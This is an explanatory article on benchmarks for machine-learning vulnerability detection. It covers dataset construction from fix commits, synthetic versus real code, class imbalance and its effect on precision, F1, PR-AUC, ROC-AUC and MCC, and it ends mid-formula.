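# Balanced Test Sets and Real-World Code in Benchmarks for Machine-Learning Vulnerability Detection

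## How vulnerability detectors are trained and scored

A vulnerability detector takes source code and labels it as containing a security flaw or not. Engineers have long built such tools from hand-written rules. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also trained machine-learning models to detect vulnerabilities, and they compare those models on benchmarks, which are collections of labeled code samples. Much of the dispute over these benchmarks is about how closely the samples resemble the code a detector is used on in practice, and whether more realistic samples are worth using if their labels are less certain.

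### Vulnerabilities, their records and their repairs

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Under the definition in the CVE Program's *Terminology*, exploiting it must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability; that is, it must let someone read or alter what they should not, or stop the system from working. A bug that prints a date in the wrong format does not qualify. The C language supplies the standard example, because C lets a program copy data into a block of memory without checking that the data fits:

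```c
void save_name(const char *input, size_t len) {
    char name[16];
    memcpy(name, input, len);
    /* ... the function goes on to use name ... */
}
```

The array `name` has room for 16 bytes, and `memcpy` copies `len` bytes into it, however many that is. Suppose the input arrives over a network and an attacker sends 200 bytes. The last 184 overwrite whatever the program keeps next to `name` in memory, possibly including the address at which execution should resume when the function ends. Random bytes there will usually crash the program, while carefully chosen ones can make it run the attacker's instructions. The repair goes just before the copy:

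```c
    if (len > sizeof(name))
        return;
```

Flaws in real projects are often harder to see. In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020) print part of the fix for a buffer overflow in pppd, the program that manages point-to-point network links on Linux. An incoming message has `len` bytes. The first `vallen` of them hold one value and the rest hold the sender's host name, which the program copies into the array `rhostname`. The original code shortened the name if `vallen >= len + sizeof(rhostname)`, but a few lines earlier it had already rejected every message in which `vallen` is larger than `len`, so this condition could never hold. The corrected line compares `len - vallen`, the length of the name, with the size of the array. Both versions contain a length check followed by a memory copy, so a reader or a detector has to work out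 what the variables stand for to tell them apart.

The pppd flaw is listed as CVE-2020-8597 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international catalogue that gives each specific vulnerability its own identifier. Authorised organisations assign the identifiers and publish a record describing each flaw. There were more than 40,000 new CVEs in 2024, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025). A second catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), sorts the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities, and thousands of products may share the same type. The copy in `save_name` is an example of *CWE-120*, "Buffer Copy without Checking Size of Input". MITRE, the American non-profit that publishes the list, files CWE-120 under the broader CWE-119, which covers any operation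 outside the bounds of a memory buffer.

Large software projects use version control, which stores each change as a "commit" containing the lines removed, the lines added and a short message explaining why. A commit that repairs a vulnerability is called a fix commit. Most datasets of real vulnerable code start from fix commits, because each one records the code before and after the repair. The two versions can be almost identical. *From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) reprints the Linux kernel's fix for CVE-2025-37791, which only adds an asterisk, changing `sizeof(rpl)` to `sizeof(*rpl)`. The variable `rpl` is a pointer, so the first expression gives the size of the pointer and the second gives the size of the data it points to. Other fixes change more code. The fix for CVE-2025-37777, where the kernel kept using memory it had already released, changes two functions in two files.

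To turn a fix commit into labelled samples, Chakraborty and colleagues label each changed function "vulnerable" in its version before the commit and "clean" in its version after. They also label every untouched function in the same files "clean". For *Devign*, Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) first discarded commits whose messages contained no security-related keyword, such as "DoS" or "injection". A team of security specialists then sorted the remaining commits by hand into those that fix a vulnerability and those that do not. The group took vulnerable functions from the first set and safe ones from the second. The work took about 600 hours. Under either method, "clean" or "safe" is a weaker label than "vulnerable", because it means only that nobody has reported or repaired a flaw in that function. "Presumed-safe code" is a more exact term.

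### One function, one answer

The usual task is function-level detection, in which the detector receives the text of a single function and predicts whether it is vulnerable. Zhou and colleagues define this as binary classification, where the model learns to map a function *c* to a label *y* that is 1 if the function is vulnerable and 0 if not. Of the 227 studies that Kaniewski and colleagues reviewed, 156 used binary classification, 90 had the model identify the type of weakness, usually as a CWE number, and 27 had it check for one given type at a time. Some studies did more than one of these.

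A function is a convenient unit because software can extract it from a file automatically, it is usually short enough for a model to take in whole, and a fix commit shows exactly which functions changed. But the detector receives no code outside the function, and whether an attacker can exploit `save_name` depends on the code that calls it. If every caller already limits `len` to 16, no overflow can happen. Lu and Lagaisse address this in their prompt, which tells language models to analyse only the function supplied and to make no assumptions about missing context.

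Most trained detectors estimate the probability that a function is vulnerable and classify it as vulnerable when that estimate passes a threshold, often 0.5. A lower threshold catches more of the vulnerable functions but also raises more false alarms.

### The main families of detector

Graph neural networks process a function as a graph instead of plain text. In Devign, the detector of Zhou and colleagues, the nodes are pieces of code such as statements and variables, and the edges join pieces related by grammar, order of execution, use of the same data or position in the text. Over several rounds, the network updates each node's numerical description from those of its neighbours, then combines all the nodes into one probability. The graph can directly connect related lines that are far apart in the text. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a loop that moves a pointer forward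 and a later line that frees the memory from wherever the pointer has ended up, which a single edge connects. Their detector, ReVeal, also uses a graph network. It balances the numbers of vulnerable and safe samples during training, leaving the test samples unchanged, and adds a training objective that pushes the two classes apart.

Fine-tuned code transformers process a function as a sequence of tokens, roughly words and symbols. A transformer is the type of neural network behind modern language models, and fine-tuning means training a network further on a narrow task after it has learned from a large body of text. *LineVul* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022) fine-tunes CodeBERT, a model pre-trained on 20 gigabytes of code, to classify functions. It also uses the model's attention weights, which reflect how strongly the tokens influence one another, to identify suspect lines. *VulBERTa* (Hanif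 and Maffeis, 2022) pre-trains its own model on C and C++ code by hiding tokens and training the model to predict them. Its tokeniser keeps C keywords and the names of common library functions, such as `memcpy`, as single tokens.

The third family consists of large language models that researchers prompt without further training. The simplest prompt gives the function and asks whether it contains a vulnerability. Other prompts first show a few labelled examples, or list things to consider, such as which inputs an attacker controls and which checks are missing. An agent runs the language model in a loop in which the model plans steps, calls tools and acts on the results, so it can look beyond the function when its designers give it access to the rest of the project.

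### Training sets and test sets

To build a detector of the first two kinds, researchers divide a labelled dataset into training, validation and test sets. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to make its outputs match the labels in the training set as closely as possible. The validation set, which is smaller, helps researchers decide when to stop training. Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, stop when the validation score has not improved for a fixed number of rounds. The published score is measured on the test set, which is not used for training or validation.

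Researchers keep the training and test sets separate because a model can memorise samples. VulBERTa, with 125 million adjustable parameters, is large enough to do so. If the same function is in both sets, the model can score well by remembering the label, so Lu and Lagaisse remove duplicates before they split the data. A prompted language model needs no training set, but its developers may have trained it on public code that includes the test functions and their fixes. It may therefore also have memorised answers, which is harder to check.

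Splitting one dataset also means that the training and test samples come from the same projects, are labelled by the same rule, and contain about the same share of vulnerable code. Chakraborty and colleagues object that such a test mainly measures how well a method fits its own dataset.

### Counting right and wrong answers

All the common scores come from four counts. If a test set has 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions, and a detector flags 60 of the vulnerable ones and 20 of the safe ones, it has 60 true positives, 20 false positives, 40 false negatives and 80 true negatives.

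| | Flagged as vulnerable | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions | 60 true positives | 40 false negatives | 100 |
| Safe functions | 20 false positives | 80 true negatives | 100 |

"Positive" means that the detector flagged the function, and "true" means that its answer matches the label. A false negative is a missed vulnerability, and a false positive is a false alarm.

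| Score | What it measures | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are correct | (60 + 80) / 200 = 70% |
| Recall | Share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| False positive rate | Share of safe functions that the detector flags | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| Precision | Share of flagged functions that are vulnerable | 60 / 80 = 75% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 67% |

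A security engineer can use recall to estimate how much the detector would miss, and precision to estimate how much of the time spent on its warnings would be useful. Here one warning in four is a false alarm. Researchers like to rank models by a single number, and F1 is suitable because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A detector with 100% precision and 10% recall has an ordinary average of 55% but an F1 of only 18%.

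A detector can get the same F1 without telling vulnerable functions from safe ones at all. One that flagged all 200 functions would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, so its F1 would also be 67%. The detector in the table does tell them apart to some extent, and its false positive rate is 20%, against 100% for the one that flags everything. Yet both Chakraborty et al. and Lu and Lagaisse list the same four standard scores (accuracy, precision, recall and F1) but not the false positive rate. Readers have to calculate it from the other scores and the class sizes.

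Recall is calculated only from the vulnerable functions in the test set, and the false positive rate only from the non-vulnerable ones. Accuracy, precision and F1 use both, so they depend partly on how many of each the researchers chose to include.

Many published test sets are split nearly evenly, like the one in the example. In the four-project collection that Zhou and colleagues labelled, 27,652 of 58,965 functions are vulnerable, or 47%. The share is this high because they drew the functions from about 23,000 commits that fix a vulnerability and about 25,000 that do not. A security team that runs a detector on its own software has to scan an entire codebase in which only a few functions have a known vulnerability. In Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, that share is very small. The team needs to know how well a score from a near-even test set carries over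 to such a codebase and, if the score drops, how much of the drop comes from the changed proportions alone and how much from the detector being worse at recognising flaws in that code.

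## Synthetic, balanced and realistic are different properties

A test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions differs from a working codebase in its proportions. It may also differ in who wrote the code, which functions represent safe code, when the samples date from, and how much of the program the detector is given. Researchers often use "realistic" to cover all of these properties, although a dataset can match practice in some and not others.

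### The parts of realism

"Synthetic" usually describes where the code came from. Juliet, a test suite distributed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contains small programs that engineers wrote with known flaws, originally to check static analysers (tools that inspect code without running it). Real-code datasets take functions from actual projects. The Draper dataset falls between the two. Researchers gathered 1.27 million functions from open-source repositories and labelled them with static analysers, so the code is real but the labels are predictions that may be wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues call such data semi-synthetic.

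Synthetic flaws can also be planted in real code, not only in toy programs. *GraftyVul* (2026) describes a system in which a language model takes vulnerabilities found by an industry partner and grafts them into open-source projects. A script then confirms each one with an exploit that reads or alters a secret hidden in the program. *CyberForge* (2026) similarly plants flaws in whole C and C++ projects and checks them by running the code.

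The share of vulnerable functions in a dataset is independent of where its code comes from. The public Devign dataset is drawn from FFmpeg, a multimedia library, and QEMU, a hardware emulator, and 46% of its functions are vulnerable. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues, 2024) counts every function in the same two projects and lists 85 vulnerable functions out of 7,071 in FFmpeg and 82 out of 7,739 in QEMU, or about 1% in each. (Partha Chakraborty's team at Waterloo wrote this paper; Saikat Chakraborty's team at Columbia developed the ReVeal detector.) These totals include flaws repaired over several years, so fewer of the known flaws were present at any one time.

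The choice of safe samples largely determines the prevalence and also affects how hard the test is. A repaired function is nearly identical to its vulnerable version, while an untouched function from elsewhere in the file may have nothing in common with it. BigVul, a large collection built from CVE records and their fix commits, has both kinds. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) reports that 94% of BigVul's 188,474 pairs of functions from before and after a fix were identical, as one would expect of functions that the fix left alone. Without these pairs, BigVul would consist of vulnerable functions and their repairs in about equal numbers. Real-Vul, the Waterloo team's dataset, goes furthest in the other direction and uses every function in a project that does not match a known vulnerable one. The team labels these presumed-safe functions "uncertain".

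Time order matters because a detector in use has learned from past flaws and has to find later ones. For FFmpeg, Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues trained on vulnerable functions repaired up to 30 May 2018 and tested on those repaired from 28 June 2018 onwards. A random split mixes the two periods, so a model may train on a 2019 repair and then be tested on a function from 2015. Splitting by date takes little work, since every commit is dated, but it is not common. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) considered 90 datasets for which the independence of training and test data is relevant. They found a split by date in 13 and no information about independence for 49.

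The last part is the unit the detector judges, which can be a slice (a few related lines), a function, a commit, a file or a whole project. The smaller the unit, the less the detector sees of the calling code and build settings. Of the 41 datasets of code samples that Nong and colleagues checked, 20 took their vulnerabilities from real projects or CVE records, but only 3 kept the code in the unit in which people deploy it, and only 2 did both. The one dataset that passed their strictest test of realism contains whole smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and are short enough to use uncut as samples.

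### Measurability

Measurability is how confidently and precisely researchers can establish a model's score on a benchmark. It requires correct labels, enough vulnerable samples, and results that stay about the same when someone repeats the test. Several steps that make a test more realistic also make it less measurable.

Labels are one reason. An engineer who writes a flaw into a program knows that it is there, but a label inferred from a fix commit is less certain because the commit may also contain unrelated changes. When a detector flags a presumed-safe function, the benchmark counts a false positive even if the flaw is real. Tests that cover more of a project include more presumed-safe functions.

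Rarity is the other reason. Suppose a detector's true recall is 60%. A balanced test of 1,000 functions contains 500 vulnerable ones, and the sampling error in measured recall is typically about 2 percentage points. If only 1% of the functions are vulnerable, the test contains just 10. Each then changes recall by 10 points, and the typical error is about 15 points. Reducing the error to about 2 points at that prevalence would take 50,000 functions. More code solves this problem if someone can label it.

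### Where the main datasets stand

The first four rows below use figures from Lu and Lagaisse. The ReVeal row uses figures from Chakraborty and colleagues, who built both the dataset and the detector of that name.

| Dataset | Code | Functions | Prevalence | Basis of the "vulnerable" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | Synthetic | 253,002 | 37% | Flaw written in on purpose |
| Devign | Real (FFmpeg, QEMU) | 27,318 | 46% | Fix commits, sorted by hand |
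| ICVul | Real (GitHub projects) | 15,396 | 41% | CVE-linked fix commits, minus suspicious ones |
| BigVul | Real (348 projects) | 188,636 | 6% | CVE-linked fix commits |
| ReVeal | Real (Chromium, Debian) | 18,169 | 9% | Fixes tagged as security issues |

Counts vary between papers because several versions circulate. Kaniewski and colleagues, for example, give BigVul 264,919 functions and a prevalence of 4.5%.

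ICVul and BigVul both start from CVE records and their fix commits, but 41% of ICVul's samples are vulnerable, compared with 6% of BigVul's. The origin of a dataset's code and the source of its labels therefore don't determine what share of its samples are vulnerable.

Devign contains real code with flaws that developers made, so it is reasonable evidence of whether a detector can recognise genuine mistakes. It is poor evidence of how many of the detector's warnings would be false across FFmpeg as a whole. Zhou and colleagues also tested on a version with only 10% vulnerable samples, and scores fell, but Chakraborty and colleagues called that imbalance artificial. Removing vulnerable functions changes the ratio, but the safe functions are still a selection and not the rest of the codebase.

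The opposite case is a synthetic suite with a realistic ratio of vulnerable to safe functions. Juliet, as counted above, has roughly 94,000 vulnerable functions and 159,000 safe ones. Keeping all the safe functions but only 1,610 of the vulnerable ones would give a prevalence of 1%. The test would show fairly well how precision suffers when flaws are rare, but it would show nothing new about code that working developers write. The vulnerable share varies widely among existing synthetic datasets. The selection from Juliet in the 2020 ReVeal study was 45% vulnerable, and FormAI, a set of C programs generated by a language model, is 80% vulnerable according to Kaniewski and colleagues.

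A benchmark can also mix real and synthetic code. Li and colleagues built BenchVul with 50 vulnerable functions and 50 repaired ones for each of the 25 weakness types that MITRE ranks as most dangerous. Where the public datasets had too few good examples, they used language models to write the rest. The equal counts make the types comparable but are also unrealistic, because in the merged public data the most common of the 25 types has 166 times as many examples as the rarest.

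### The ReVeal study of 2020

The claim that detectors collapse on real code goes back largely to Chakraborty and colleagues. They collected fixed issues tagged "security" from the trackers of Chromium and the Debian Linux kernel, and labelled the functions in the affected files as the previous section describes. They tested four published detectors on the resulting 18,169 functions, 9.16% of which were vulnerable. The detectors were VulDeePecker and SySeVR, which read slices of code as sequences of tokens; one by Russell and colleagues, which reads whole functions that way; and Devign. They also used a version of the FFmpeg and QEMU data with 22,361 functions, 45% of them vulnerable.

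Each detector was tested as originally trained and again after retraining on part of the real data, with 30 random splits. F1 was on average 73% below the published values without retraining and 54% below with it. The table gives F1 in per cent. The bottom row, calculated here from prevalence alone, is the F1 of a detector that flags every function.

| Detector | Published | Original training, Chromium and Debian | Retrained, Chromium and Debian | Retrained, FFmpeg and QEMU |
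|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 85.4 | 12.2 | 15.7 | 35.2 |
| SySeVR | 85.2 | 10.4 | 30.3 | 56.0 |
| Russell and colleagues (trained on Juliet) | 84.0 | 11.2 | 15.2 | 45.6 |
| Devign | 73.3 | 16.7 | 29.9 | 57.2 |
| Flagging everything | n/a | 16.8 | 16.8 | 62.1 |

Weak detection explains part of the low precision. Without retraining, VulDeePecker, SySeVR and Devign had a precision of 9% to 11% on Chromium and Debian, where flagging functions at random would give 9%. The figures printed for a fourth detector, Russell, are inconsistent with each other at that prevalence. Retrained on FFmpeg and QEMU, all four had a precision between 47% and 54%, against 45% for random flagging. Nearly half of those functions are vulnerable, so the low precision there cannot be explained by vulnerable functions being rare.

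In the last two columns, Devign's F1 is 57% on the near-balanced FFmpeg and QEMU data and 30% on Chromium and Debian, but the lower F1 is no sign that Devign had become worse at recognising flaws. On FFmpeg and QEMU it flagged 63% of the vulnerable functions and about 44% of the safe ones, while on Chromium and Debian it flagged 27% and about 5%. It therefore told the classes apart better on Chromium and Debian, despite the lower F1. The false positive rates are approximate because they are calculated from the printed precision and recall, which are medians over many runs. The comparison is also between two different models, since Devign was retrained.

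Changes other than the balance also contributed to the fall from the published scores. Most of the original tests used synthetic or simplified code. After VulDeePecker's preprocessing, 67% of the samples in its own data were duplicates, compared with 26% in the ReVeal data. Devign's published F1 of 73% dropped to 57% on the same two projects, apparently without any change in the kind of data. Zhou and colleagues had not released their code, so the Columbia team wrote its own version and could not reproduce the result. The splits were random, so time order was not a factor. The fall of "more than half" combines the effects of all these differences and does not measure the effect of realistic prevalence alone.

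In the study, the precision of all five detectors, including ReVeal, varied more from run to run on the Chromium and Debian data than on the near-balanced data. The middle half of VulDeePecker's runs spanned 7.5 points of precision on the Chromium and Debian data and 1.8 on the near-balanced data, although Devign's two spreads were almost the same. Recall showed no consistent pattern.

Balancing the training data is a separate choice from balancing the test data. ReVeal balances only its training data, by deleting some safe samples and interpolating new vulnerable ones between existing ones. This raised recall from 15% to 61% and F1 from 22% to 41%, but lowered precision from 46% to 31%. A team with little time for false alarms might reasonably prefer the model trained without balancing, despite its lower F1.

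### Adding real code to synthetic training data

If synthetic code is easy to produce and well labelled, a detector might need only a little real code in its training set. *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (Farmer, Ufuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with VulGNN, a graph network with 1.1 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the transformers it was compared with. Every training set contained 33,360 synthetic functions from Juliet, plus between 0% and 100% of the 419,164 training functions in a version of DiverseVul, a real-code collection, merged with five older datasets. All the test functions came from that merged collection, at its natural ratio of about one vulnerable function to 12 safe ones.

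With Juliet alone, accuracy was 62%. Adding 10% of the real functions, about 42,000, raised it to 90%, but a detector that flagged nothing would be right about 92% of the time on such a test set. F1, a more informative measure here, was 31% with a tenth of the real functions and almost 40% with four tenths, compared with about 15% for a detector that flagged everything.

Real code helped a good deal, but it is less clear how much of the gain came from the code being real, since the first step also more than doubled the size of the training set. The synthetic code contributed little visible benefit, as VulGNN reached an F1 of 40% when trained on the real collection without Juliet.

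The added functions also came from the same projects as the test functions, and a team scanning new software would not have such functions to train on. In a separate experiment, without Juliet, Farmer and colleagues held out 95 entire projects. Recall fell from 45% to 21%, and F1 from 40% to 18%. Some of the fall in F1 is due to the prevalence of vulnerable functions, which was under 4% in the held-out projects, judging by the printed scores. Prevalence does not explain the fall in recall, which shows that the model had learned a good deal about particular projects.

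Li and colleagues got a more favourable result for synthetic data. A model trained on TitanVul, their cleaned collection of real functions, reached 77% accuracy on BenchVul, and adding generated examples of rare weakness types to the training data raised this to 87%. They kept generated samples from appearing in both the training and test sets. But the same language-model procedure produced the extra training data and part of BenchVul, so some of the gain may come from the model learning that procedure's style. Testing on real functions alone would show how much of the gain remains without that overlap in style.

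### Do accurate labels cost realism?

In their 2025 review, Kaniewski and colleagues place the common datasets on a scale from most synthetic to most realistic, extending a figure from the ReVeal paper. They describe a trade-off between accurate labels and realism. Synthetic data has accurate labels because its creators controlled the flaws, but it lacks the complexity of real software. Data from real projects has that complexity, but its labels are noisy.

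Juliet and BigVul sit at opposite ends of a trade-off between realism and label accuracy, but several other datasets do not fit it. VinJ, a tool that injects artificial flaws into existing functions, produced 686,000 samples at 0.4 seconds each. The functions come without their surrounding code, and Nong and colleagues report that only 69% of the tool's output is actually vulnerable, so nearly a third of the labels are wrong. VulnPatchPairs has real functions, but half of its samples are vulnerable by design, and earlier checks cited by Li and colleagues found only 36% of its fixes valid. Giving up realism does not make labels accurate unless somebody controls or checks the flaws.

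Realistic data can also have accurate labels. PrimeVul merges four real-code datasets, and only 2.9% of its functions are labelled vulnerable, a smaller share than in BigVul. Yet 86% of its fixes were valid under the same checks, against 25% for BigVul. PrimeVul kept a "vulnerable" label only where the function was the only one the commit changed, or where the CVE description pointed to it. This presumably excludes many flaws whose repair spans several functions, which makes the dataset less varied.

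The two-way picture leaves out size. Nong and colleagues argue that the effort of checking labels limits how large a dataset can grow, and their counts for executable benchmarks support this. They graded 16 of 24 as fully real-world, and 23 of the 24 had independently checked labels, partly because running an exploit counts as a check. One of these benchmarks began with 448 CVEs and ended with 23 usable ones. *RealVuln* (2026) makes a similar trade-off without exploits, with 796 findings labelled by hand in the unmodified code of 26 repositories, or about 31 per repository. The full set is large enough for a fair estimate of a scanner's overall recall, but many weakness types probably have too few findings to rank two scanners that perform alike.

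## How the share of vulnerable code changes the scores

A detector can have the same recall and false positive rate on a working codebase as on a balanced test set and still lose most of its precision, because vulnerable code is usually a much smaller share of the codebase. Anyone who knows those two rates and the share of vulnerable code can calculate the loss in advance.

### Working out precision

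Suppose a team scans N functions and a share p of them is vulnerable. The detector has recall r and false positive rate f. It flags a share r of the pN vulnerable functions, which makes prN true positives, and a share f of the (1 − p)N safe ones, which makes (1 − p)fN false positives. Dividing the true positives by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

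The table shows the formula's results for a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate. Each row is for a scan of 12,800 functions.

| Prevalence | Vulnerable functions | True positives | False positives | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,400 | 5,760 | 640 | 90% | 90% |
| 6% | 768 | 691 | 1,203 | 36% | 52% |
| 2% | 256 | 230 | 1,254 | 16% | 26% |
| 1 in 128 | 100 | 90 | 1,270 | 7% | 12% |

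In every row, the detector flags 90% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Only the ratio of safe to vulnerable functions changes, from 1:1 in the top row to 127:1 in the bottom row.

The lower rows are within the range of published figures. BigVul has a prevalence of about 6%, and PrimeVul's 2.9% is a little above the third row. The last row uses a ratio for Linux kernel code changes from *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025). The paper gives two ratios of vulnerable to safe commits for Linux, 1:127 and 1:217, and the counts for its test set come to about 1:170. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests one vulnerability in every 500 C functions written by experienced developers. At that rate, the same detector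 would have a precision of under 2%.

The formula is a version of Bayes' theorem and is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a function is vulnerable by r/f, which is 9 for this detector. On a balanced set, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1. When 1 function in 128 is vulnerable, they rise from 1 to 127 to only 9 to 127. For half the warnings to be real, r/f would have to be 127, which at 90% recall means cutting the false positive rate from 10% to about 0.7%.

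Security researchers have long known this problem as the "base-rate fallacy". *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces it to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson on intrusion detection, the task of spotting attacks in network or system activity. Axelsson argued that a useful detector needs a very low false alarm rate as well as high recall, because attacks are so rare. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) gives an example with much better numbers than those in the table. A detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches when there is one attack to every 100 harmless events.

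### Scores for detectors that do nothing

Prevalence also sets the score that a useless detector gets, so readers need it to judge whether a published number is good.

A detector that flags nothing is right about every safe function and wrong about every vulnerable one, so its accuracy is 1 − p. Guo and colleagues tested on functions from Pidgin, a messaging program, of which 29 are vulnerable and 8,612 are not. A detector that flags nothing would be 99.7% accurate on these functions. The detector in the table above is right about 90% of each class, so its accuracy is 90% at every prevalence. When fewer than one function in ten is vulnerable, it is less accurate than flagging nothing.

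A detector that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a precision of p. Its F1 works out at 2p/(1 + p).

| Prevalence | Accuracy when flagging nothing | F1 when flagging everything | F1 of the 90%/10% detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 90% |
| 46% (Devign) | 54% | 63% | 89% |
| 6% | 94% | 11% | 52% |
| 2% | 98% | 4% | 26% |
| 1 in 128 | 99.2% | 1.6% | 12% |

An F1 of 60% on the public Devign data is lower than the F1 from flagging every function as vulnerable. On a dataset where 2% of functions are vulnerable, an F1 of 26% is more than six times what flagging every function would score. Raw F1 scores are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different shares of vulnerable code.

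Recent papers that use balanced sets account for detectors that flag everything in different ways. *AEGIS* (2026), which tests on 435 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul and their 435 repaired versions, adds the false positive rate to the usual four scores to expose such detectors. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) makes accuracy its main score for the same reason. Accuracy is a sensible choice on a balanced set, where flagging everything and flagging nothing both score 50%, but it would be a poor choice elsewhere. The test in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) has no safe functions, so false positives are impossible, precision is 100%, and accuracy equals recall. A model that always answered "vulnerable" would get a perfect result on all four scores.

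### Which scores depend on prevalence

If researchers add more safe functions of the same kind to a test set, recall and the false positive rate stay the same apart from sampling error, because each covers only one class. Precision falls, and so does F1. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models, includes a derivation that makes the dependence plain. In the notation used here it comes to

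F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f(1 − p)/p)

where the last term multiplies the false positive rate by the number of safe functions per vulnerable one. Accuracy is p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − f), so it moves with prevalence too unless the detector does equally well on both classes.

Each of these scores applies to a single threshold. To compare detectors across all thresholds, researchers commonly use the area under one of two curves. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is called PR-AUC.

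Adding safe functions to a test set can lower PR-AUC while leaving ROC-AUC unchanged. For example, a detector might rank six functions from most to least suspicious in the order vulnerable, safe, vulnerable, safe, safe, safe. There are eight ways to pair a vulnerable function with a safe one, and the vulnerable function ranks higher in seven of them, so ROC-AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. One common way to calculate PR-AUC is to average the precision at each vulnerable function's position. Here the average of 1/1 and 2/3 is 0.83. If each safe function is replaced with ten like it, the vulnerable functions rank higher in 70 of 80 pairs, so ROC-AUC is still 0.875. But the second vulnerable function now ranks below ten safe ones, so the precision at its position falls to 2/12 and PR-AUC drops to 0.58.

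A detector that ranks code at random has a ROC-AUC of 0.5, whatever the share of vulnerable code. Its PR-AUC equals that share, as Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, so it is 0.5 on a balanced set and 0.09 with ten negatives to each positive. A PR-AUC of 0.09 can therefore be no better than random on one dataset and very good on another with far less vulnerable code. Two of the detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested on Linux commits had a PR-AUC of 0.005, about the share of vulnerable commits in the test set, and a ROC-AUC of 0.497, so their rankings were no better than random.

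Researchers disagree about whether to use the area under the ROC curve or the precision-recall curve when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer the precision-recall curve, because a ROC curve can look excellent while most warnings are false. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* illustrates the same point with a class ratio of 1 to 100. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, wanted a score that stays stable when prevalence changes, and compared 18 scores across 156 simulated datasets with different prevalence. ROC-AUC varied least, both in the value it gave a model and in how it ranked several models.

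McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common belief that rare positives are in themselves a reason to prefer PR-AUC. They prove that the two areas differ in how they weight false positives. ROC-AUC is 1 minus the average of the false positive rates at the score of each vulnerable function. PR-AUC divides each of those rates by the share of all functions flagged at that threshold, multiplies the average by the share of safe functions, and subtracts the result from 1. Few functions are flagged near the top of the ranking, so a mistake there lowers PR-AUC far more than one further down. In their view, the choice should depend on what the model is for. PR-AUC suits a security team that will read only the top 50 warnings, because mistakes among those 50 matter most to the team. Someone asking whether a new model separates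 the classes better in general has no reason to weight one mistake above another, so ROC-AUC fits that question.

McDermott and colleagues also show that PR-AUC can favour groups with a higher share of positives. In a simulation with two groups, one 5% positive and the other 1%, choosing models by PR-AUC improved the ranking mostly within the 5% group, and in one version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Their concern was fairness between groups of people, but a vulnerability dataset that merges hundreds of projects could show the same effect, since some projects contribute many known flaws and others hardly any.

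The choice of score matters much more when positives are rare than when the data is balanced. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini et al., 2019) ranked 30 models on each of 614 public datasets, most of them fairly balanced. Even the two scores that agreed least had an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means identical rankings. But on the four datasets with under 1% positives, many pairs of scores often disagreed about which model was best. That is a small sample, but the result fits how the scores are calculated.

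### Matthews correlation and VD-S

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), another common score in this field, is the correlation between the true labels and the detector's answers. It is 1 when every answer is right, 0 for guessing and −1 when every answer is wrong. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* recommends MCC when sampling has inflated the share of positives in the test set, because precision would then be misleading.

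MCC does not remove the problem, however. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, show that it can be written with the flag rate b as

MCC = (r − f) × √( p(1 − p) / (b(1 − b)) )

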